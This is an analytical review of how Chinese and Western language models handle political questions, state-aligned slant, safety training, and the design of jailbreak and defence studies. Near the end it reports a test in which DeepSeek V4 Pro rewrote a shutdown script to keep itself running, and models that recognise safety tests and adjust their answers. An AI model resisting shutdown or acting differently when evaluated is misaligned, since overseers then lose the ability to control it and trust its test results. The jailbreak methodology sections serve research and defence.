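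Whether a model openly refuses a question seems to depend more on its developer than on the language of the question, at least in the models Pan and Xu tested. The same can't be assumed of slant, because American models become noticeably more favourable to Beijing when they answer in Chinese, and Kimi K2 Thinking's agreement with official talking points falls from about a quarter in Chinese to almost nothing in Spanish.

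### What an English-only study can claim

An English-only study can show that a model has a political restriction. R1's blank reasoning and template answers, for example, appear in English. Such a study can also measure how often the restriction affects English prompts, which is enough for an experiment conducted in English.

An English test can't show that a model is free of restrictions. GLM-Z1 would have passed one with no refusals and accurate answers throughout, and Kimi K2 Thinking would have looked only mildly affected. A researcher also can't estimate the Chinese result by adding a fixed amount to the English one. In Liu and colleagues' study, the effect of organising people was about the same in both languages, but the effect of naming China was only a third as large in Chinese as in English.

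Writing prompts in English also doesn't reliably keep political training from affecting an experiment. It may work fairly well for GLM-Z1, but not for R1 or for the Qwen3.5 models, which Frank found gave slanted answers in both English and Chinese. To support a claim about how a model behaves in Chinese, a researcher needs Chinese prompts as sharply worded as the English ones, ordinary questions in both languages as controls, and a scoring method that counts deflections and state-aligned answers.

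## State-aligned values and their spread beyond questions about China

Researchers usually study a language model's values by giving it survey questions and counting its answers. If a Chinese model sides with the government on most questions, that could be because it has a stable preference, has learned the official line, or did not answer some of the questions.

A model has a stable preference if it takes the same side however the question is asked, including on subjects its developer never covered in training. "Preference" here means a pattern in the answers, not a feeling. A model that has only learned an official line repeats approved positions on particular subjects, often in fixed phrases, and may answer quite differently in another format. Refusals can also shift the result without the model taking any side, because evaluations usually exclude refused questions from the count.

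Rewording the question is the simplest way to test for a stable preference. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) asked several models each question in three wordings. Every model reversed its stance on at least one topic, and Mistral did so in 11 cases. Only DeepSeek did not agree that China fails to respect minority rights, but an answer to a single wording would be weak evidence of a preference in any of these models.

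DeepSeek doesn't always favour China either. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) asked models to evaluate the same policy with the endorsement of the United States, the European Union, China or Russia. When DeepSeek had to justify its evaluation, it began to rate policies much lower if China or Russia endorsed them. This is hard to reconcile with a general preference for China, but DeepSeek could still follow an official line on Taiwan or Tiananmen.

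Broader surveys also suggest that Chinese models defend the Chinese government without sharing the general values of the Chinese public. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared how ten Chinese and ten American models answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the World Values Survey with the answers of thousands of people in both countries. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model to answer as a Chinese person, made only a slight difference.

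### How missing answers change the result

Suppose a model gets 100 questions about government policy. It refuses 40, and 45 of its 60 answers favour the government. Researchers would usually report the favourable share as 45/60, or 75 per cent. But nobody knows how the model would have answered the other 40, so the share across all 100 questions could be anywhere from 45 per cent, if all 40 answers had been critical, to 85 per cent, if all had been favourable.

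With *N* questions, *f* favourable answers and *m* missing ones, the true share lies between

*f*/*N* and (*f* + *m*)/*N*

The width of this range is *m*/*N*, the refusal rate. A refusal rate of 40 per cent is realistic, since Ito and Takaguchi found a similar rate of refusals and hedged answers in Chinese models.

The figure of 75 per cent would be about right if the model refused questions at random, but models tend to refuse the most sensitive ones. This could make the figure too high or too low. A model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen might otherwise have repeated the official account, which would raise the share. But when García-Ferrero and colleagues suppressed Qwen's refusals, it gave a factual timeline of the killings, which would lower the share.

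Some researchers use a score from −1 (critical) to +1 (favourable) instead of a percentage. They then have to decide what a refusal is worth, and in this example the decision matters more than most differences between models:

| Treatment of the 40 refusals | Score |
|---|---|
| Count as critical | −0.10 |
| Count as neutral | +0.30 |
| Leave out | +0.50 |
| Count as favourable | +0.70 |

Waight and colleagues ran into this problem when they repeated their *Nature* study on newer models. According to their online *Model Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5 per cent of 828 political prompts in at least one language, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8 per cent. Under the original method, a judge compared each refusal with the answer in the other language. The refusal usually lost the comparison, so it was in effect scored as criticism. The researchers excluded the refused prompts for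 the new models.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers about China were more favourable in Chinese in 59 per cent of the comparisons left after the exclusions. If the model refused questions about China as often as other questions, the figure could be anywhere from 46 to 68 per cent, a range that includes 50 per cent, or no difference between the languages. The real range is probably narrower, because many refusals concerned leaders of other countries and cited a policy of non-interference.

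A small difference between languages also doesn't mean that a model is balanced. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score is low partly because its English answers already praise China's "whole-process people's democracy". To detect this, Waight and colleagues compared the models directly in *Cross-Model Audit*, using the Bradley–Terry formula. It gives each model in each language a strength *π*, chosen to fit all the judges' comparisons:

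P(*i* is more favourable than *j*) = *π*_i / (*π*_i + *π*_j)

On China, judges would rate DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer as more favourable than the average model's about 98 per cent of the time (odds of about 40 to 1).

Another way to deal with refusals is to force a choice. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, wrote 79 scenarios in which two countries clash, for example when one shoots down the other's military aircraft. They labelled the countries A and B, asked which had acted more justifiably, and read the probability that the model gave to each letter before it wrote anything. They also asked which had acted *less* justifiably, because a model that favours China should switch letters between the two questions, unlike one that is only biased towards the letter A. Only 31 scenarios passed this check in at least 70 per cent of the combinations of model and language.

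Forcing a model to choose between two letters doesn't always solve the problem. In English, Mistral's chat model assigned the two letters a combined probability of only 9 per cent, so the comparison ignored the other 91 per cent. Qwen2.5's chat model assigned them 99 per cent, which makes its result much easier to trust. Even then, the test measures a one-letter verdict that ordinary users rarely request.

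### How much Chinese models differ

*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes a test in which the evaluation company Vals AI asked hundreds of open questions on sensitive Chinese subjects. The questions concerned facts, opinions or what ought to happen, and were asked in English, Russian, Spanish, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. Vals AI scored answers from −1 to +1, with mixed answers at 0, and let readers choose whether to count refusals as 0, count them as +1 or exclude them.

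A developer's country is informative but doesn't settle how a particular model will answer. The six models with the strongest pro-China lean in the main ranking were all Chinese: DeepSeek R1, Qwen3.8 Max, Tencent's Hy4 Preview, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. The 11 least pro-China models all came from outside China. However, the seventh most pro-China model, Solar Pro 4, came from South Korea and ranked above four Chinese models, and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro leaned less towards China than Gemini 4 Argon did.

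Models from the same company can also differ. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes when asked whether China violates human rights, and cited documentation by the United Nations, journalists and human rights organisations. The larger GLM-5.3 was sixth in the ranking. This one answer from GLM-5.3 Flash rules out a blanket restriction on criticising the government, but doesn't establish how often the model does so.

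Most of the recent Chinese models rarely refused to answer and often endorsed official positions. DeepSeek's latest model was the exception. It had a high refusal rate on political topics, so its placement depends more than the others' on how a reader scores refusals.

Vals AI also told the models that they were running inside a company in the United States, mainland China, Russia or Taiwan. The American setting generally reduced the pro-China lean, and some models gave answers more favourable to China when the company was on the mainland. Running Chinese models in software for coding agents usually made them refuse less and repeat official positions less often. Forcing yes-or-no answers also changed the results, sometimes by a lot, and made models more likely to reason about what the tester expected.

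These shifts are evidence against a stable preference in the models that showed them. A model that favours Beijing more when it works for a firm in Shanghai than for one in Chicago seems to be adapting to its audience. A values study that uses one format and no stated user measures the model under only one set of conditions, so the score may not hold for an agent built on the same model.

Vals AI counts an answer as pro-China if it agrees with an official position, takes the side of government authority, or describes the Chinese government positively from a Western liberal-democratic perspective. An accurate answer about falling poverty in China could meet that definition. The score is useful for ranking models, but the scale has its own standpoint, and a score of zero doesn't mean that a model is neutral or accurate.

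### Questions about other countries

Much of the evidence so far suggests that political training affects answers about China but has little effect on answers about other countries. Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen refused few of Liu and colleagues' requests set outside China. In Booz Allen Hamilton's *What's in America's Code?* (2026), Chinese models refused programming tasks on subjects sensitive to the Communist Party but completed otherwise identical tasks about Russia.

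The most direct challenge to this view is *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava. Its author asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and, separately, about Taiwan. The questions ranged from cuisine and geography to elections, human rights and the war in Ukraine. Claude scored how far each answer drifted from the country in the question. A score of 2 meant material about China had replaced much of the answer, and a 3 meant the answer hardly mentioned the country and resembled official Chinese rhetoric.

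Kimi K2.5 switched to official messaging in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi wrote one sentence about Australia and then turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. Just under 10 per cent of the English answers about countries other than Taiwan (551 of 5,760) scored 2 or 3, and about two thirds of these were complete diversions. All four models answered questions on cuisine, geography and education normally.

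One of the most sensitive questions asked about each country's policy on Taiwan, which makes it a question about China's own territorial claims. Its high scores suggest that it was among the ten topics in CEIAS's published averages. If so, multiplying the average by ten, subtracting the Taiwan figure and dividing by nine gives the average rate for the other nine topics.

| Model | Ten most sensitive topics | Policy on Taiwan | Other nine topics (calculated) |
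|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 75% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 81% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 14% | 86% | 6% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 42% | 4% |

Kimi and DeepSeek still have high rates without the Taiwan question, so the effect clearly extends to other countries' politics. Qwen's effect nearly disappears without that question. On political opposition, Kimi failed 69 per cent of the time and DeepSeek 19 per cent. The published average for all four models is 23 per cent, so Qwen and GLM must have averaged about 2 per cent. In English, the older view that the effect is limited to questions about China holds up fairly well for these versions of Qwen and GLM, if those questions include China's territorial disputes. In Mandarin, it fails for GLM-5, whose rate on the ten topics rises to 62 per cent.

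The topic mattered, but the country's relations with Beijing made no clear difference. This suggests that Kimi and DeepSeek learned to react to words such as "opposition" or "human rights" wherever they appear. A developer could cause this accidentally by training a model on many approved answers about human rights in China and few ordinary answers about human rights in Estonia.

The company hosting the model may also have caused this pattern. CEIAS used OpenRouter, which can send requests for the same model to different companies, and some of these may add hidden instructions. An instruction to follow official positions on politics could produce the same results. CEIAS asked each question only once and didn't test downloaded weights. It also tested no Western models, although an ordinary chatbot habit is unlikely to explain why an answer about Australia included one of Xi Jinping's slogans.

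Even so, the result exposes a weakness of matched pairs. If a model gives the official line on 90 per cent of sensitive questions about China and on 30 per cent of the same questions about other countries, the measured effect is 60 points. The comparison subtracts the 30 per cent that has spread to other countries, along with the model's ordinary caution. Comparing the model's answers about other countries with another model's can recover some of that spread. The American models that Liu and colleagues tested refused none of the requests set abroad, so the 11 to 13 per cent refused by Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen may reflect some spread of political training as well as general caution.

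State-aligned values may spread beyond politics. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found bias in R1's answers about culture and lifestyle, but CEIAS did not find this in newer models. Vals AI saw some models, including OpenAI's most recent image model, use official terms implying that Taiwan belongs to China during routine tasks.

Hirundo has reported that Qwen3-Coder wrote vulnerable code more often for a US defence contractor than for a Chinese one. As Luria describes the test, the model built the same web service for different clients, and a ready-made attack could exploit a flaw in 70 per cent of the versions for the US contractor, compared with 59 per cent for the Chinese one. The finding covers only one model and has not been replicated. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*,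 Hirundo chose the task because it had shown the clearest gap among 11 in a small trial, so the effect on programming in general could be much smaller.

### The search for a neutral baseline

Researchers need a baseline to say that a model leans towards Beijing. They usually choose an American model, and Llama is the most common choice among those with open weights. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared the internals of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found a political feature in each.

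They ran the same text through both models and recorded the activations in a middle layer. Then they trained a crosscoder, which breaks each model's activations down into a few hundred active "features" from a large common dictionary. A feature is a direction in the activations that often, though not always, corresponds to a recognisable idea. An ordinary crosscoder tends to find features that both models share, because a shared feature helps to reconstruct two sets of activations at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model:

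*a*_Qwen ≈ Σ_shared *f*_i *q*_i + Σ_Qwen only *f*_j *q*_j

*a*_Llama ≈ Σ_shared *f*_i *l*_i + Σ_Llama only *f*_k *l*_k

Here *f* is how strongly a feature is active, and *q* and *l* are its directions in Qwen and Llama. Training adjusts the features until the sums match the real activations as closely as possible. If Qwen represents something in a way that Llama doesn't, it fits best in the part reserved for Qwen.

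The training used 100 million pairs of activations from web pages and chats, with no text labelled as political. Another language model then described each feature from the passages that activated it most, and the researchers picked out descriptions that looked concerning. In Qwen's part of the dictionary, they found a feature for alignment with the Communist Party and narrower ones for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. In Llama's part, they found one for American exceptionalism.

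The researchers tested whether these features affect behaviour by adding or subtracting them while the models wrote. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when they added the Party feature and gave a more truthful answer when they subtracted it. Adding the American feature to Llama turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority. Neither feature had much effect when translated into the other model. When the researchers amplified the features on questions about other countries, Qwen brought up the Communist Party and Llama brought up America.

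Jiralerspong and Bricken made the discovery without labels, but earlier research had led them to expect ideological features. They selected these from many exclusive features, most of which made no meaningful difference to behaviour. However, the Party feature appeared in every training run, and they found a similar one in a DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen3-8B.

A researcher who treats Llama as a neutral baseline is therefore measuring the difference between two trained models, each with political features of its own. In Bladon and Bent's study, all three Western models moved against China after post-training, by between 0.72 and 2.04 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that a model sides with China). So part of the difference between a Chinese chat model and a Western one can come from the Western model.

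The evidence that these features slant the models' normal answers is much stronger for Qwen than for Llama. Subtracting Qwen's Party feature changed what the model told users about Tiananmen. Llama's ordinary answer was already balanced, and subtracting its American feature had no effect that the researchers could interpret. The American feature was also less reliable, since it appeared in only two of three runs with the same settings.

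Comparing a model with governments is also difficult. On the divisive United Nations resolutions examined in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026), China voted in favour 84.8 per cent of the time, Mexico 92.6 per cent and Brazil 87.5 per cent. A model that approved every resolution would therefore agree with China on more than four fifths of them, even if it had learned nothing from the Chinese government. Refusals aren't neutral either, as *PowerBench* (2026) found that models refused more often when the user or target was from China or one of its allies, even on control requests where no power was at stake.

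A better approach is to report how the model compares with its own pretrained version, with models from several countries, and, where the question has a factual answer, with documented facts. Researchers can use those facts to show that an answer about Tiananmen is false or incomplete without deciding which model is neutral.

### State media in the training data

Some of the slant comes from pretraining. Waight and colleagues matched 1.64 per cent of Chinese documents to state-coordinated media, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Western developers have used such text too. Given the first ten words of phrases typical of state media, GPT and Claude models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of them word for word.

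The slant that Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2 survived ordinary post-training, so a developer who only dropped the political examples from post-training would leave this influence in place. Training aimed at the slant might reduce it, but the experiment didn't test that.

The same source may help explain some of the spread to other countries. When Waight and colleagues asked GPT and Claude models about Russia and North Korea, a judge found the answers to questions asked in Chinese more favourable than those to questions asked in English in 53.5 to 77.8 per cent of comparisons. There was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. Chinese state media could plausibly produce this difference, since they cover friendly governments gently. But CEIAS found that China's friends and rivals got the same treatment in Kimi and DeepSeek, so those two models probably need another explanation.

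Bladon and Bent conclude instead that post-training creates geopolitical bias. They compared seven models before and after post-training. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from −0.15, close to neutral, to +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in favour of China. It favoured China much more strongly over the United States (+4.34) and Japan (+4.39) than over Indonesia (+0.78).

That conclusion is well supported for Qwen2.5 but weakly supported as a general rule. Six of the seven models moved in the direction of their developer's country or region, and a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in eight. The other three Chinese chat models ended up close to neutral or slightly against China. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a pretrained model may have leanings that a choice between two letters doesn't reveal.

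The two studies also covered different topics. Government-scripted news often covers Xi Jinping and the National People's Congress, but much less often covers which of two countries was right to shoot down an aircraft. A model could learn how to describe Chinese institutions from pretraining and learn to side with China in disputes from post-training. Changing the post-training would then remove much of its tendency to side with China but leave its descriptions of Chinese institutions largely intact.

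Developers can't easily filter out the first kind either. Only 12 per cent of the documents that matched state-coordinated media came from known government or news websites, so a filter that blocked those sites would miss most of them.

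## How thin the safety training is, and what that does to jailbreak studies

In post-training, a Chinese model learns political restrictions and also learns to refuse requests for malware, weapons and other dangerous help. Researchers who study jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's refusals, need to know how well the model learned to refuse these dangerous requests. Safety training is thin if it covers few kinds of harmful request or fails when someone rewords a request.

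People often say that Chinese open-weight models have thin safety training, but this combines three claims that need separate measurements.

| Claim | Measurement |
|---|---|
| The model refuses few harmful requests | Share of plainly worded harmful requests it refuses |
| Its training covers few kinds of harm | The same share, calculated separately for hacking, biology, fraud and so on |
| Its refusals fail on rewording | Share of the requests it first refused that it later fulfils |

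A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. If it refuses a share *r* of harmful requests, and rewording recovers a share *s* of those, then the total it fulfils is

fulfilled = (1 − *r*) + *r* × *s*

A model that refuses 95 per cent of requests but fulfils four fifths of the refused ones after rewording ends up fulfilling 81 per cent of all requests. A model that refuses only 60 per cent, but fulfils just a tenth of those after rewording, ends up fulfilling 46 per cent. The first model looks much safer if the test doesn't include reworded requests.

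A study that measures how often a model refuses harmful prompts also needs to test harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran 46 tests on more than 120 models and found that a model can score 99.3 out of 100 for safety while refusing one in three harmless requests.

### CAISI's results for DeepSeek and GLM

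NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. When testers combined overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent for the US reference models.

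The 94 per cent figure combines the first and third claims. R1-0528 may rarely refuse these requests even without a jailbreak, or it may usually refuse them but so weakly that a jailbreak works. To tell which, a researcher needs to know how often it answers the same requests without the jailbreak.

Ten months later, CAISI got very different results from another Chinese model, reported in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai was formerly called Zhipu, and GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. CAISI gave it 30 clearly malicious cyber requests, first plainly and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so even when one worked, the user might have learned little.

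The test had only 30 requests, so each one accounts for 3.3 percentage points, and a model that refused all 30 could still have a true compliance rate of up to about 10 per cent. Even with that uncertainty, GLM-5.2's rate is far from 94 per cent.

GLM-5.2's safeguards had gaps. The model answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test but much more often than the American ones. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 also never refused on ten tasks that asked it to develop working exploits for known software flaws. Security researchers do this work for defensive reasons, so it isn't obvious that a model should refuse. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards react to an openly malicious purpose but don't fully prevent help with hacking when the user doesn't state one.

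In its comparison with American models, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, with no added filters. It tested Claude and GPT-5.5 as the public uses them, including separate classifiers that block certain subjects. This is a sensible way to compare what a malicious user could get from each system. But part of the gap may come from those classifiers, so the comparison doesn't establish how much better the American companies *train* their models to refuse.

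Chinese models also differ in how well they resist jailbreaks. In June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, the Singapore laboratory Neo Research found that a three-year-old jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but not on Qwen3.6-Max or Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. One jailbreak isn't enough to rank the models. Resisting a famous old prompt may only mean that the developer included it in training, and a filter could have helped Qwen3.6-Max, since Alibaba has sold its Max models as a hosted service. DeepSeek's failure is more informative, because the company had three years to prepare. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American research group FAR.AI also found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle across high-risk areas.

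### Whether the developer's country is the right variable

The broadest comparison of open models gives little support for a simple division by country. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models from 13 families on their own machines, using five standard sets of harmful requests and 56 jailbreak techniques. They scored each model by its attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that produced an unsafe response. For each set of requests, they took the highest rate that any of several additional attacks achieved, then averaged these rates over the five sets. The ranking therefore reflects how models behave under heavy attack, not how often they refuse a plain request.

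| | Family | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Three safest | GPT-OSS | OpenAI, United States |
| | Qwen3-Next | Alibaba, China |
| | Gemma 3 | Google, United States |
| Three most vulnerable | Seed-OSS | ByteDance, China |
| | DeepSeek-R1 distilled models | DeepSeek, China |
| | Mistral v0.3 | Mistral, France |

Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, the model whose political refusals García-Ferrero and colleagues removed, was the second safest of the 32 models. A model can evidently have both heavy political training and strong safety training.

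Eight of the 13 families are Chinese, three American and two French. If nationality had nothing to do with safety, the top three would include at most one Chinese family nearly a third of the time. So the ranking is compatible with a modest American advantage but can't establish one.

The study's results call for some caution because the judge, Alibaba's safety classifier Qwen3Guard, may apply Qwen's standard of what counts as harmful. The researchers took a majority vote over nine judgements of each response, which reduces random error but wouldn't remove a shared bias. They also all work for Huawei, a Chinese company, but they rated Huawei's openPangu model below Llama-3.1-8B, an American model more than a year older, so they don't seem to have favoured their employer.

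Safety often varied widely between models from the same company. Qwen3-Next and a July 2025 update of Qwen3 were significantly safer than the original Qwen3 and Qwen2.5. Mistral's low position comes from an early 7-billion-parameter model, and its December 2025 successor had an attack success rate 40.2 per cent lower. A paper that cites "Mistral" or "Qwen" without a version could be describing either the safer or the less safe models. This matters a good deal for Qwen because many of the research tools that make it convenient were built for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.

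The training method also affects safety. DeepSeek's distilled models were consistently less safe than the Qwen and Llama models they started from. A developer who distils for better reasoning may include few refusals in the new training data, and the model can lose some of the safety behaviour it had learned.

Deniz and colleagues found an even larger effect from a form of distillation in which the smaller model learns only from text that another model wrote and never gets corrections on its own attempts. The distilled model scored 2.6 out of 100 for robustness, compared with 56.9 for a model with the same base architecture. This score measures whether small changes in wording cause mistakes on ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, so it isn't a jailbreak rate. But the gap shows that models with the same architecture can respond very differently to rewording.

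The developer's country therefore predicts political refusal fairly well but safety training poorly. Chinese companies face the same political rules, but the national standard's 31 risks don't name hacking or weapons, so each company decides how thoroughly to train its models to refuse such requests. The exact model version and its measured refusal rates are much better guides to safety training. Chinese and American models may still differ on average, especially in biology, where CAISI found every Chinese model it tested more willing to answer than the American ones.

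### Strict models whose refusals don't last

Liu and colleagues measured the third kind of thinness with 144 harmful political requests, separate from their matched pairs. Whenever a model refused, an automated search tried other wordings that were meant to keep the task the same. The Chinese models eventually fulfilled 74.5 per cent of the requests they had first refused in English.

This doesn't mean that any given rewording works three times out of four. The search could make up to 64 attempts on each request. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

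P(success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If attempts were independent, a 2.1 per cent chance of success on each would be enough to reach 74.5 per cent over 64 attempts, but only about 16 per cent over eight. Real attempts aren't independent, because the search uses earlier failures to choose later attempts, but the calculation shows how strongly the result depends on the number of attempts allowed. For this reason, the 74.5 per cent can't be compared directly with CAISI's 94 per cent, which also came from different requests and a different method.

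Across all the models, strictness was essentially unrelated to robustness. Several Chinese models were among the strictest when asked plainly, but rewording the requests easily got them to comply. Only Claude and Gemini combined fairly high strictness with strong resistance to rewording, though they were not the strictest. Gemini's strictness depends on the measure. The rewording test counted every unfulfilled request towards strictness, whether or not the model refused it, while in Liu and colleagues' other test Gemini openly refused few of the harmful political requests.

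The share of refusals that fail after rewording can also make a strict model look worse than it is. Suppose model A refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, including many borderline ones, but answers 45 of those 90 when they are reworded. Model B refuses only the 50 most serious requests and answers 10 of them when reworded. Half of A's refusals fail, compared with a fifth of B's. But A answers 55 requests in total and B answers 60, so a determined attacker would get slightly more out of B. If a study publishes the refusal rates before and after rewording, readers can calculate both the share of refusals that fail and the total number of requests answered.

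Liu and colleagues call their attack results preliminary. They tested only political requests, so the 74.5 per cent figure may not apply to requests for malware. Some of the refusals that the attacks got past may also have come from the hosting services' keyword filters, which are easy to avoid by rewording, so a researcher would need to repeat the test on downloaded weights.

### Why a weak model can hide a strong attack

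Thin safety training makes it hard for jailbreak studies to measure how much better a new attack is. If an existing attack already succeeds on 94 per cent of requests, a better one can add at most 6 percentage points, compared with up to 92 on a model where the existing attack succeeds on 8 per cent. A researcher who tested a major improvement only on R1-0528 might conclude that it made little difference.

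Percentage points distort the comparison near either end of the scale, which odds make easier to see. Suppose the new attack raises success on R1-0528 from 94 to 98 per cent. The odds of success go from about 16 to 1 to 49 to 1, so they roughly triple. If the attack multiplied the odds by the same amount on the American models, success would go from 8 to about 21 per cent:

| | Existing attack | New attack | Gain | Prompts needed to detect it |
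|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly defended model | 94% | 98% | 4 points | about 370 |
| Well-defended model | 8% | 21% | 13 points | about 105 |

The last column gives the number of prompts needed per attack for an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference, with a separate set of prompts for each attack. The effect on the odds is the same in both rows, but the researcher with the weaker model needs more than three times as many prompts to find it. With only 100 prompts, she would probably report that the two attacks were equally good. The odds also might not change by the same factor on both models, so she can't use this calculation to predict the result on a model she hasn't tested.

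The opposite error occurs if a study leaves out how the model responds to the same requests without a jailbreak. Suppose a model fulfils 40 of 100 harmful requests when asked directly and 60 with a jailbreak. The jailbreak added only 20, so a paper that reports just the "60 per cent success rate" makes its effect look three times as large as it was. This mistake is most likely with models that refuse few requests or whose safety training has gaps. If a model refuses nearly everything when asked directly, the success rate and the gain are almost the same.

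Thin coverage can also make a jailbreak seem to work better on some topics than others. If a model reliably refuses hacking requests but already answers most biology questions, the jailbreak can raise compliance far more on hacking. A researcher might then conclude that it works especially well for hacking, when there were just few biology refusals to overcome.

A better test uses a model that refuses nearly all the plain requests and on which the existing attack succeeds perhaps a third to half of the time, so a new attack has room to do better or worse. Where success rates are near 100 per cent, a researcher can score how much relevant information the answers contain, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, because two attacks that both succeed on 95 per cent of requests may still differ in how useful the answers are.

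A model with thin safety training is adequate for some purposes. One vulnerable model is enough to show that an attack can work at all. A researcher collecting harmful answers to train a classifier may prefer a model that gives them readily.

### Why the same model flatters a defence

The range problem is reversed for defences, which have more room to show improvement on a model with thin safety training. A defence can lower a 94 per cent attack success rate by up to 94 percentage points, but it can lower an 8 per cent rate by only 8. A 70-point improvement on R1-0528 would therefore be arithmetically impossible on the American models.

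Reporting the proportion of attacks stopped only partly solves this. A defence might recognise 80 of 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly familiar ones. On a model where 94 of the prompts work, it would leave between 14 and 20 working. A well-defended model, on which only 8 prompts work, might already resist the same 80 because of its training. Adding the defence would then stop none of those 8.

The defence may still make a model refuse more harmless requests, an effect that Deniz and colleagues found systematically with stronger safety training. A few extra refusals could be acceptable on a weak model if the defence stops most attacks, but a company with a well-defended model might add the same refusals for almost no benefit. Defence studies on Qwen or DeepSeek therefore need to test harmless prompts as well as attacks, and to include at least one comparison model that starts with strong refusals.

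*DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), by the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI, compares the August 2026 version of V4 Pro with and without service-level guardrails. The guardrails improved its resistance to attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points out of 100, depending on the kind of risk, with the largest gain in biology. Where attacks succeed only 8 per cent of the time, a defence can add at most 8 points, less than half the smallest of these gains.

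The same assessment found that jailbreaks adapted to the model lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points. A score can fall 65 points only if it starts at 65 or higher, so the August version must have behaved safely in most of the tests without jailbreaks in at least one risk area. That makes it more useful for attack research than a model on which nearly every attack already succeeds. The drop also fits Liu and colleagues' finding that a model can refuse readily and still comply under pressure.

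### DeepSeek's shutdown test and release policy

Concordia also tested what V4 Pro does when it is about to be shut down. The model kept itself running by rewriting the shutdown script in 40 per cent of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12 per cent with them. The 40 per cent figure matters more for researchers who download the weights. But Concordia ran both versions through an API, and a downloaded copy with different settings might behave somewhat differently.

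DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment, but agreed not to review or change the findings, and the fee didn't depend on them. Another Chinese safety group reached a similar result in October. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the group found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down.

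The exact percentages are uncertain because V4 Pro often showed signs of recognising the shutdown test as a test. A model that suspects an evaluation might behave better than usual, which would make the 40 per cent figure too low, or it might treat the scenario as fiction and play along, which would make the figure too high.

Non-Chinese models have this problem too. Neo Research measured how often models recognised a misalignment test and adjusted their answers. The rate was nearly 80 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, 60 per cent for Kimi K2.6, 39 per cent for GLM 5.1 and 17 per cent for the April version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Concordia found the August version substantially safer, so a study that names only "V4 Pro" omits an important detail by not saying which version it tested.

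On 3 December 2026, about a week after Concordia's assessment, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy for managing severe risks. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest existing ones and assigns it to one of three tiers, as 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes:

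| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety evaluations |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | Further risk analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an internal ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading hosted models | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin, and the committee's approval |

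Before DeepSeek releases any model openly, it will test the model without the hosted service's guardrails. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that a model needs separate approvals for the hosted service and for the release of its weights. This is a clear improvement for researchers, because the company will evaluate the form of the model that they use.

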